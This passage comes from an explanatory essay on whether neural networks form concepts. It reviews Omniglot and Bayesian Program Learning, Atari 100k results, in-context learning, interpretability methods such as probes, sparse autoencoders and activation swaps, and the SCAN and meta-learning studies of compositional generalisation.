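A bigger limitation is that the model can only choose among concepts it already has. The set {2, 8, 16, 64}, the powers of two without 4 and 32, also fits the four examples. Because it is smaller, the second factor favours it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People never consider this set, and the model cannot select it because it is not among the 5,083 hypotheses that Tenenbaum put in. A few examples are enough only because the learner has already ruled out nearly everything else. In these terms, people would have done better than Marcus's number-copying networks because they would have started with different priors.

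### Handwritten characters

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) applied this approach to the harder problem of learning a new handwritten character from a single picture. They collected a dataset called Omniglot, with 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, and recorded the pen strokes as well as the finished drawings. Nobody could list every possible character in advance, so their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), builds its hypotheses out of parts and treats each character as a short program for drawing it.

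BPL assumes that a drawing comes about in three stages:

1. Composing the character. The model chooses how many strokes it has and builds each stroke from a library of small pen movements. It also decides where each stroke begins, which can be at the start, at the end or along the length of an earlier stroke, or somewhere separate.
2. Drawing it once. The model runs the program with small random changes to the movements, position, size and slant, since nobody draws a letter the same way twice.
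3. Inking the page. The model turns the path of the pen into a grid of black and white pixels.

For a single drawing, the probability of the whole process is

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) · P(θ|ψ) · P(I|θ)

where ψ is the character, θ is one particular way of drawing it and I is the resulting image. The library of movements and the probabilities come from 30 background alphabets, none of which appear in the tests.

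To learn a new character, BPL infers from an image how the character was drawn. A fast procedure proposes ways of dividing the image into strokes, and a slower search refines the most promising ones and keeps the best few as programs for drawing the character. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, BPL adjusts these programs to fit it and calculates how probable the second image is given the first. The probability is high if the same strokes in the same arrangement could have produced both.

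In the main test, people and models saw one new character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and BPL 3.3%. The error rate was 8.0% for a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images match, and 13.5% for an ordinary image network. When the researchers allowed BPL only one stroke per character, so that it could no longer combine parts, its error rate rose to 14.0%.

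BPL could also draw new examples of a character. Judges who compared these with people's drawings identified the machine's 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and 59% of the time when they watched the characters being drawn. When BPL invented new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, judges identified the machine's 49% of the time. BPL used the same representation to recognise a concept, produce examples of it and form related ones.

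However, BPL's designers built in the knowledge that characters are drawn with pens, which gave it a large head start. It also did not capture some structure that people notice, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the optional crossbar on a 7.

### How networks caught up at recognition

Many researchers used Omniglot, but often in an easier form. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes a popular version in which the wrong answers come from other alphabets and so look less like the right one. This version also counts rotated characters as new ones, which brings the training set to 4,800 characters instead of the original 964. A leading method, the prototypical network, had an error rate of 4.0% on this version. When Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original task, its error rate was 13.7%, about the same as that of the simple network of 2015.

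They found less progress on drawing and inventing characters. The networks' new examples of a character tended to vary too much or too little, and no new model had attempted all five Omniglot tasks.

Two years later, a network did outperform people on the original recognition task. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) used the attention mechanism of language models to compare the parts of two images. The network had an error rate of 2.5% without any additional training characters. It made no errors when it could assume that each of the 20 pictures in a test matched a different example, which allows a process of elimination.

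It did much worse with less background training. Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so Lake and colleagues had also tested models with only five. The error rates were:

| Model | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple image network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |

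BPL hardly needs the other 25 alphabets because its designers had already supplied the most important information, whereas the networks had to learn everything from the drawings. The five-alphabet test also puts the networks at a disadvantage compared with people. Someone who knows only one alphabet has still spent years looking at objects and scribbling on paper, while these networks had seen nothing but five alphabets.

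By 2021, a network could learn to recognise a new character from one example as well as a person could, after enough training on other characters. It is less clear that it learned what a person learns. Polis and Ilin's network outputs only the probability that two images match, so it cannot draw the character or break it into parts. It compared corresponding strokes on Omniglot, but on photographs it gave more weight to similar textures than to matching parts. What it learned looks more like a refined percept than a concept.

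Background training may not be necessary either. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) presents a model that uses none, and reports that the model produces convincing new characters and that its recognition is "good (albeit not excellent)".

### Frostbite

Lake and others' second challenge, the Atari game Frostbite, requires a long series of decisions, whereas recognising a character takes only one. It tests how much experience a learner needs before it can play well. The player hops between moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo, dodges bears and geese, and must reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

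Lake and colleagues calculate that DeepMind's agent practised for the equivalent of 924 hours, while the professional gamer it competed with had about two. The agent still got less than 10% of the gamer's score. Later versions reached 83% and 96%, but they learned slowly. The version that reached 83% was at 46% after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two members of Lake's team watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched or beat the gamer's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes. This was an informal test on two people who knew what they were trying to show, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

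Researchers have since made scarce experience a standard test. The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which comes to 1.85 hours of play per game, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Under this limit, an agent called DreamerV3 scores 3,377 on Frostbite, as *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports. Random play scores 65, so on a scale from random play to the human score this is

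(3,377 − 65) / (4,335 − 65) ≈ 0.78

In about two hours, this agent gets most of the way to the gamer's score, whereas its predecessor had barely improved on random play. The two results come from somewhat different test procedures, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large jump.

Newer agents are not always better at Frostbite. DyMoDreamer averages 157% of the human level across the 26 games but scores only 722 on Frostbite, about 15% of the way from random play to the human score. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports an average score of 1,939 for its agent over five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1,000 to 2,800.

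Very high scores on a few easy games, such as Breakout and Boxing, also raise the averages and can make the agents look better than they are. DyMoDreamer's median score is 71% of the human level. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, avoid this problem by averaging only the middle half of the scores. On this measure, an agent called BBF reaches 84% of the human level, and their own agent, which averages the estimates of five such networks, reaches 96%.

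These gains came mostly from learning more from each frame. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe how BBF uses a large network, trains on its stored experience more often, periodically resets some of its layers and learns to predict its own later internal states. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. These agents start with no knowledge of ice, bears or igloos.

This weakens a 2016 argument by Lake and others, who thought people learned quickly because they never start from scratch. Agents that do start from scratch now come fairly close to people on many games with two hours of play, so learning a game quickly is weaker evidence of human-like concepts than it seemed then. People still need minutes where the agents need hours, and they can do more with what they learn. Lake and colleagues suggest asking a Frostbite player to get the lowest possible score, to beat a friend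 by a small margin, or to touch every ice floe exactly once. Someone who understands the game can try any of these immediately. Atari 100k measures only the score, so good results on it are no evidence that an agent could do the same.

### Learning from a prompt

All of these game agents learn by changing their weights, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed during in-context learning. To explain how a model can learn with fixed weights, *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) compares in-context learning with metalearning, in which researchers train a network to learn.

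The researchers prepare a large number of short episodes. In each one, the network receives a few demonstrations, such as three unfamiliar characters with the labels A, B and C, and then a query, such as a new drawing of one of them. Training adjusts the weights θ to increase

p_θ(answer | demonstrations, query)

A character labelled A in one episode may be labelled C in the next, so memorising labels doesn't help, and the network can do well only by using the demonstrations. After enough training, it can label characters from alphabets that were not in its training data, without further changes to its weights.

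Language models don't need specially prepared episodes like this, because ordinary text contains many of them. An article may introduce an unfamiliar term, explain it and use it again a few sentences later. A model that learns the term from the explanation will predict the later sentences better. For example, if it gives the right word a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/1000, its loss on that word falls from 6.9 to 1.4. Training a model to predict the next token therefore rewards learning quickly within a text, although the developers never set that as a goal.

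A current language model shown 16, 8, 2 and 64 would presumably suggest 4 and 32, but a sceptic could reply that it already had the concept. Its training data is full of powers of two and probably includes Tenenbaum's paper, so the examples may only have indicated which familiar concept to use.

This is probably right about many successes, but it applies to people too. Tenenbaum's participants already knew what a power of two was, and they worked out from four numbers that it was the concept in question. A model that does the same has shown the ability the game was meant to measure. Neither result shows that people or models can learn a concept they did not already have.

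To test that, researchers need concepts that cannot have been in the training data. One way to get them is to give words new meanings at random. Irie and Lake describe an experiment by Lake and Baroni in which "jump" stood for one symbol in one episode and a different symbol in the next. The network had to work out the current meaning from the demonstrations and apply it in phrases such as "jump twice", and it generalised about as well as people did. This is good evidence that a network can learn an arbitrary new meaning from a prompt, without retrieving it from its weights.

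But these new meanings were very simple, and the network had practised on many episodes of the same kind. Irie and Lake expect a skill learned this way to fail on problems very different from those in training. A weaker version of the objection therefore still holds, which is that the network was learning a new concept of a familiar kind. The same is true of BPL, which had already learned from 30 alphabets, and to some extent of children, who become better at learning words as they get older.

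### Millions of words and trillions

Even if language models learn quickly from a prompt, they first need to train on a huge amount of text. Irie and Lake put the training data of the best models in the trillions of words, while children learn language from millions. A child who heard 10,000 words a day for ten years would hear 36.5 million words. A model trained on ten trillion words would get about 270,000 times as many.

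However, the child and the model learn different things. The child can also see and handle what people are talking about, and gets answers to questions. The model learns a great deal besides language, including more law, medicine and programming than any ten-year-old knows. We can't tell from a word count how much of the text it needed to learn language and how much it needed for each of the other subjects.

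It is also unclear which part of human learning to compare with pretraining. A network starts with random weights, but a newborn's brain has already been shaped by a very long period of evolution. If pretraining corresponds to childhood, models learn far less efficiently than people. If it corresponds to evolution and childhood together, the fairer comparison is between a model learning from its prompt and an adult learning something new, and the difference in efficiency is much smaller.

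Irie and Lake think that ordinary life may give children the right kind of practice, because they have to learn new words quickly and use them in new combinations straight away. Researchers could test this by training a network on similar experience, perhaps including video from cameras on children's heads, in roughly the amount that a child gets. In 2024 Irie and Lake knew of no successful metalearning model trained in this way. If one learned new concepts as easily as a child does, that would mean language models need trillions of words to make up for having the wrong kind of data. If it failed, that would suggest that children start with something the networks lack.

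## How trained networks represent concepts

A test score is indirect evidence about concepts, because the same answers can come from a concept or from a shortcut. Researchers can get more direct evidence from a neural network by recording every number inside it while it runs and changing those numbers to see what happens. Nobody can do this with a person, but it is difficult to work out what the numbers represent.

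### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. Suppose they want to know whether a language model registers that a sentence is in the past tense. They run the model on a few thousand sentences and record the activity at one layer, which is a list of numbers x. They then train the probe to estimate the probability that the sentence is in the past tense:

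p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where w·x means multiplying each number in x by its own weight and adding up the results. Only the probe's weights change, not the model's. If the layer held just two numbers and training settled on w = (2, −1) and b = 0, activity of (1.5, 0.5) would give a probability of 0.92, and activity of (0, 1) would give 0.27.

If the probe also does well on new sentences, information about tense is present in that layer. This means little unless the probe is simple, because a complex probe could work out the tense itself. A large network can tell cats from dogs in a photograph, for example, but it computes the distinction from pixels that don't themselves represent the concept "cat". When a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to identify tense, the model's earlier layers must already have done most of the computation.

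A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. For example, a probe might be able to read tense from a layer only because the layer represents individual verbs. Probes also detect only the properties that researchers think to test for.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features in a network without choosing them in advance. They can't just inspect the nodes one by one, because a single node often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes as a network representing more features than it has nodes, so that each node helps represent many features.

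The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rebuild the activity x as a weighted sum of feature directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each direction d is a list of numbers as long as x, each f says how active that feature is (zero or more), and b is a constant. There are usually many more directions than there are numbers in x. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for calculating the f's, to reduce

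(reconstruction error)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The second term penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any one input. Some versions limit the number of active features instead.

To see the penalty's effect, suppose the activity is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second rebuild the activity perfectly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third also rebuild it perfectly, with a penalty of only 5λ. Training therefore favors the reconstruction with one active feature.

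Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature and give it a name. The features range from the part of speech of the current word to the Golden Gate Bridge. These names are guesses, since a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might really stand for San Francisco landmarks. The choice of λ and the number of directions also affects how finely the autoencoder divides concepts, so its features are better seen as hypotheses about what the network represents.

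### From spider to ant

Researchers test such a hypothesis by changing the network's activity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. They strengthen a feature by adding a positive multiple of its direction to the activity, or remove it by subtracting the part of the activity that lies along that direction.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continues with "8". If the model reaches this answer by reasoning, it must first identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

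The researchers found their directions with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it measures how a small change in the activity at a given layer would affect the model's chance of producing that token, immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get one direction per token at each layer. The directions represent things the model could put into words, whether or not it does.

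In the middle layers, the "spider" direction was strongly active. The researchers then swapped it with "ant":

h_new = h + (c_ant − c_spider)v_spider + (c_spider − c_ant)v_ant

Here h is the activity, the v's are the two directions, and the c's are the amounts of each in h. If h contained 8 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" before the swap, it contains 1 of "spider" and 8 of "ant" afterward, and the rest of h stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer was "6".

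A model that had only memorised a link between webs, legs and the number 8 would not be expected to answer 6 after the swap. Over a larger set of prompts, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. The model therefore used "spider" before it had computed "8", which is evidence against the possibility that the swap simply replaced some "8" in the "spider" direction with some "6" in the "ant" direction.

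On 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These rates are far above chance, because the predicted answer had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one representation can serve many purposes. They swapped the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a way the lens doesn't capture.

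These directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but they seem to matter a lot for reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers built representations of hidden concepts without using the lens, then split each one into the part along these directions and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the first part. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the first part to a plan someone is aware of making, and the remainder to the unnoticed processing that adjusts their posture. The comparison is about what the representations do, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a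 small example on an open model.

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to name or has no name at all. Its readings are also mostly meaningless in about the first third of the layers.

### Information that is present but unused

Another experiment shows that finding a concept inside a model does not establish that the model relies on it for every related task. The model read passages in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it processed the question accompanying each passage. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

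The model used its representation of "Spanish" to answer questions about the language, but evidently relied on something else to write in it. "Spanish" was readable from the model's activity about equally often in all these tasks, so a probe would have shown no difference between the tasks.

The model also kept to a fixed line width when continuing a text that had one, although no number was readable through the lens. When it was asked how many characters were in a line, numbers did appear in the lens, and swapping them for others changed its answer.

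Probes show only that information about a concept is present in a network's activations, so researchers use interventions to show that the network uses it. Neither method shows that the concept is general, since a direction that affects the output in one kind of prompt may do nothing in another. To test for generality, researchers have to change the language, format or task and check whether the same representation still has the same effect.

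### Concepts shared between languages

Translation is a good test of whether a network represents concepts, because it can change every token in a sentence and preserve its meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic, asking for the opposite of "small" in different languages activates the same core features for smallness and oppositeness. These trigger a concept of largeness, which the model translates into the language of the question. Larger models share more of these mechanisms between languages.

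Gurnee and colleagues found that models use such shared representations. They asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in its middle layers. When they swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

English may have this role only because it dominates the training data. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models retrained on different mixtures of languages formed shared representations even without English or any dominant language.

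This is evidence against the strongest version of the sceptical claim, that networks have only more or less refined percepts. Constantin's test was whether a category survives a change in the raw data, and 小 and "small" have less in common than two versions of an image at different resolutions. A sceptic could reply that the model groups words by the similarity of their contexts, which would make "small" a very high-level percept. But that percept would still do much of what Constantin wanted from a concept, because it stays stable when the data change, combines with "opposite" and affects the answer.

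### General representations and the ones that do the work

Results are less favorable when the format of a question changes. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms, synonyms and past tenses, in four open models. They presented each relation as a list of examples in English, a list in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

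Attention heads are the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A large model has thousands of them, and the researchers ranked them in two ways.

One way to rank attention heads is by their effect on the model's answer. Given "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", a model should answer "Dirty". The researchers mismatched the example pairs, as in "House → Cold, Eagle → Small", then replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of "Dirty" rose. Adding up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects gives what they call a function vector.

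The other ranking measured generality. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar for prompts about the same relation, whatever the format, and different for prompts about different relations. Adding up the outputs of the top heads gives a concept vector.

The top heads in the two rankings were almost entirely different. In the largest Llama model, the two top-20 lists had no heads in common, and the two top-50 lists had one.

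The vectors also had different effects when the researchers added them to a model's activity. In one test, the prompt gave examples of antonyms, then of English words translated into French, and ended with "salty". Without an added vector, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows how adding vectors for "antonym" changed that probability.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
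|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| French examples | beginnings of French antonyms up 31 and 27 points | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The function vector encoded the format of the examples along with the concept of an antonym, while the concept vector had much less of this problem. This case was unusually favorable to concept vectors, which generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched.

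So these models have fairly general representations of relations, but rely mostly on ones more closely tied to a particular format to produce their answers. Similarly, a person might understand antonyms but answer multiple-choice questions by a separate trick. However, the researchers chose the heads by two different criteria and could have missed any that contribute to both in a more spread-out way.

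### How models and people divide up the world

A model's categories could be stable and still differ from people's. Opiełka and colleagues cite several studies that found similarities between models' and people's representations, including one by Du and others (2025) on the dimensions that models and people use to compare objects.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They grouped the items by the similarity of each model's representations and checked how well the groups matched people's categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small, old model, reached 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times its size.

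The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's representations reflected this, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38.

However, the main comparison used each token's initial embedding, before any attention is applied. A current model would presumably rate robins as more typical birds if asked, so it must encode that information somewhere. The correlations were even weaker at the later layers where categories were clearest, but the researchers still measured only how close "robin" was to "bird", and a model could store typicality in some other form.

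Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress categories more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by

L = I + β · D

where I is the number of bits that an item's category tells us about which item it is, and D is the average squared distance between the items and the centre of their category. Eight animals in two groups of four have I = 1, and eight groups of one have I = 3. Larger groups thus reduce I, but usually increase D. The models' groupings had lower scores than people's categories, which the researchers take to mean that models favour statistical efficiency and people keep richer, more flexible categories.

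I don't find that step in their argument necessary to explain the result.

The distances come from the models' representations, and the grouping method chooses groups that keep those distances small. People's categories were not chosen this way, so they would be expected to score worse even if models and people optimized for the same things. The scores also had no clear relation to the models' results on a general knowledge test.

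### Likeness to the human brain

Some researchers compare networks directly with recordings of brain activity. Part of a network can resemble the brain during a task without doing the task in the same way. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested for this by removing the attention heads most like the brain and observing the effect.

People and 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters completed abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The people saw icons while the researchers recorded electrical activity from the front of the scalp, and the models saw words or symbols. For each pair of the eight patterns, the researchers measured how much people's brain responses to the two patterns differed. They counted an attention head as brain-like if its outputs differed between patterns in a similar way.

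How brain-like a head was had almost nothing to do with its effect on the right answer, with an average correlation of 0.017. The researchers then removed heads in order of rank and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number of random heads:

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
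| Most general representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most brain-like | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing the brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, but the brain-like heads were a poor guide to where the models solved the task.

One group of attention heads focused most on the odd one out, such as the lone B in AAABAAA. People tended to look there too, and this similarity appeared in all 17 models. Yet removing 800 of these heads from one Llama model lowered its accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. Another group attended to repeated items. Removing 130 of those heads lowered the model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, although a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the activity of later heads.

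The study used a single averaged brain measure and only eight patterns, which give 28 pairs to compare. Removing a head can also have little effect because other heads do the same job.

Other studies have found that likeness to the brain matters more. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to match brain recordings less closely while trying to preserve their ability to predict text. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept the likeness. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes work on 18 models in which removing the units that respond selectively to language did far more damage than removing random ones. Those units were also more brain-like.

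These results are compatible because the tasks differ. The review also reports that a model's similarity to the brain correlates with its command of the rules and patterns of language, not with its ability to use language to get things done. Completing AAABAAA depends little on grammar. Similarity to the brain may therefore indicate something about how a model processes language, but much less about how it reasons with concepts.

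### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues raise a different worry, that a network can behave perfectly and still have a badly organised representation. They compare two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by picking the ones they liked from a set of 15 to be the parents of the next set. The researchers trained the second network from random weights, using gradient descent, to copy the first one's picture of a skull. The two pictures look identical.

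The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can make the mouth taller or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the last layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

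No test of their outputs can tell the skull networks apart, because they give the same output for every input. This makes them a harder case than the programs LOOK-UP and EQUATION, which a wider test could distinguish. The difference between the networks would matter if someone wanted to adapt them, for example to draw a different skull.

This experiment differs greatly from training a language model. Training on one picture does little to make a network learn that skulls are symmetric, whereas a language model's training data includes addition in countless contexts. The bred network also inherited its symmetry from ancestors that people chose for how their pictures looked. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether its representation becomes unified, which would be a better comparison.

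Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It did so three times out of three, as if it had separate ways of adding stationery and poultry. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have a single concept of addition, or its separate methods may now cover more cases.

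The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues suggest that current models are somewhere in between. If a model had one "France" for questions about capitals and another for questions about languages, a single swap would not have changed both answers. But many of the swaps failed, and the model that kept writing Spanish had more than one way of tracking a language. Researchers could test addition similarly by disabling the part of a current model that adds up pencils and seeing whether the model can still add up chickens.

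## Combining concepts and applying general rules

Someone who understands "jump", "left" and "twice" also understands "jump left twice", even if they have never heard the phrase before. Handling new combinations of parts that were each learned separately is called compositional generalisation, and it is much of what makes concepts useful. A person who learns ten verbs, four directions and three numbers of repetitions has learned 17 things and can understand 120 instructions that use one of each.

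General rules are useful for a similar reason, since "all men are mortal" applies to any man, including one nobody has mentioned yet. GPT-3 could add up pencils but not chickens, so it seemed to lack a rule for addition that applied to any object.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how people do this. They defended the classical theory of mind, in which thinking consists of operations on symbols. The symbols combine into larger structures, as words combine into sentences, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks, hoped to explain intelligence without such structures.

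The argument starts from the fact that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. Anyone who can think that the cup is inside the bowl, for example, can also think that the bowl is inside the cup. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity. The classical theory explains it easily, because both thoughts consist of the same parts combined by the same operation. A network might handle one thought but not the other, depending on its training.

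They accepted that someone could build a classical symbol system out of a network, but then the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware they ran on. *Systematicity redux* summarises this as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a language of thought out of a network, they have no alternative to the classical theory.

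Two questions about a network are whether it combines concepts systematically and, if so, whether it uses something like symbols to do it.

### The SCAN experiments

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the behaviour with a dataset called SCAN. It contains 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions:

- "jump left" means turn left, jump.
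- "jump left twice" means turn left, jump, turn left, jump.
- "jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times over.
- "jump after walk" means walk, jump.

They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 versions and held back different commands for testing:

| Commands held back | Best accuracy on them |
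|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Commands needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks were good at recombining familiar pieces. Even when trained on only 4% of the commands, they got about 93% of the others right. But they failed almost completely on commands that combined "jump" with other words, although they had seen "jump" on its own thousands of times and had seen "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination.

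"Turn left" was easier because turning left is also part of the correct response to commands like "walk left", so the networks' training examples had included that action in combination with others. Even so, one of the successful networks could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", a mistake that a person who understood "and" would not make.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objects that some very simple models do well on SCAN without compositional generalisation, and proposes a harder variant. A high score on SCAN is therefore weak evidence of systematicity, but the objection does not explain a score as low as 1.2%.

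### Length, unfamiliar words and combination

The low scores on SCAN had more than one cause. In the length test, the networks failed partly because they ended their output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct number of actions, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

With this help, the network got 95.8% of the 24-action commands right, but only 22.8% of the 48-action ones. If it had made slips at a constant rate, doubling the number of actions would have squared its accuracy:

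0.958² ≈ 0.92

The actual drop was far larger, so the network must have made more errors per action on the longer sequences. Length may not be the only cause, because the longer commands also joined phrases that had never appeared together in training.

The network had trouble with "jump" partly because the word was unfamiliar. A network that has only seen "jump" alone has little basis for treating it as the same sort of word as "walk". The network's representation of "jump" was accordingly unlike those of the other commands. The closest was "run", with a similarity of 0.15, whereas "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

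Lake and Baroni therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of them, accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. Someone who knew what "twice" does to a verb would not need 32 examples to apply it to "jump", so unfamiliarity with the word explains only part of the model's errors.

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a cleaner follow-up test by Loula and colleagues (2018) that used only familiar words. They trained networks on each word in other phrases, then tested them on new arrangements such as "jump around right". They found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation than the original tests had, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

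### Training a network to combine

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) got much better results by changing the tasks they trained a network on. They used a standard transformer, the type of network behind language models, and added no symbolic components. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), is a form of the metalearning that Irie and Lake describe.

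In each episode, the network has to interpret a new instruction in a tiny artificial language. The examples might be:

- "lom" means red
- "pif" means blue
- "lom gat" means red, red, red

If the new instruction is "pif gat", the answer is blue, blue, blue. The next episode has a different, randomly generated grammar, in which "gat" might stand for a colour.

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a similar task, with 14 examples and 10 new instructions:

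| | People | MLC network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the rules exactly | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave each word one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with each answer sampled according to the probability the network assigned it. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it made no errors. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did worse on the task than both people and the MLC network, according to Devitt, who wrote New York University's announcement of the results.

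The network's human-like errors are less impressive, because Lake and Baroni deliberately included such errors in its training at about the rate people made them. The people's errors are still interesting, because some critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied that human thought is less rule-like than the pair claimed, and people in this study broke simple rules about a fifth of the time, often in predictable ways.

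MLC also brought the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test below 1%. It did about as well on COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas. These results cover new words and new combinations of words. MLC did not solve SCAN's length test or the parts of COGS that involve new sentence structures, so practice at one kind of generalisation did not produce the others.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ordinary networks cannot be systematic, but a weaker one to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why thought is systematic. The MLC network is systematic because its training rewarded systematicity, and the same architecture without that practice was much worse at predicting people's answers. Perhaps people need practice too, but Lake and Baroni were modelling the skills of adults, not how people acquire them. A defender of the classical theory could also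 say that training had built a symbol system inside the network.

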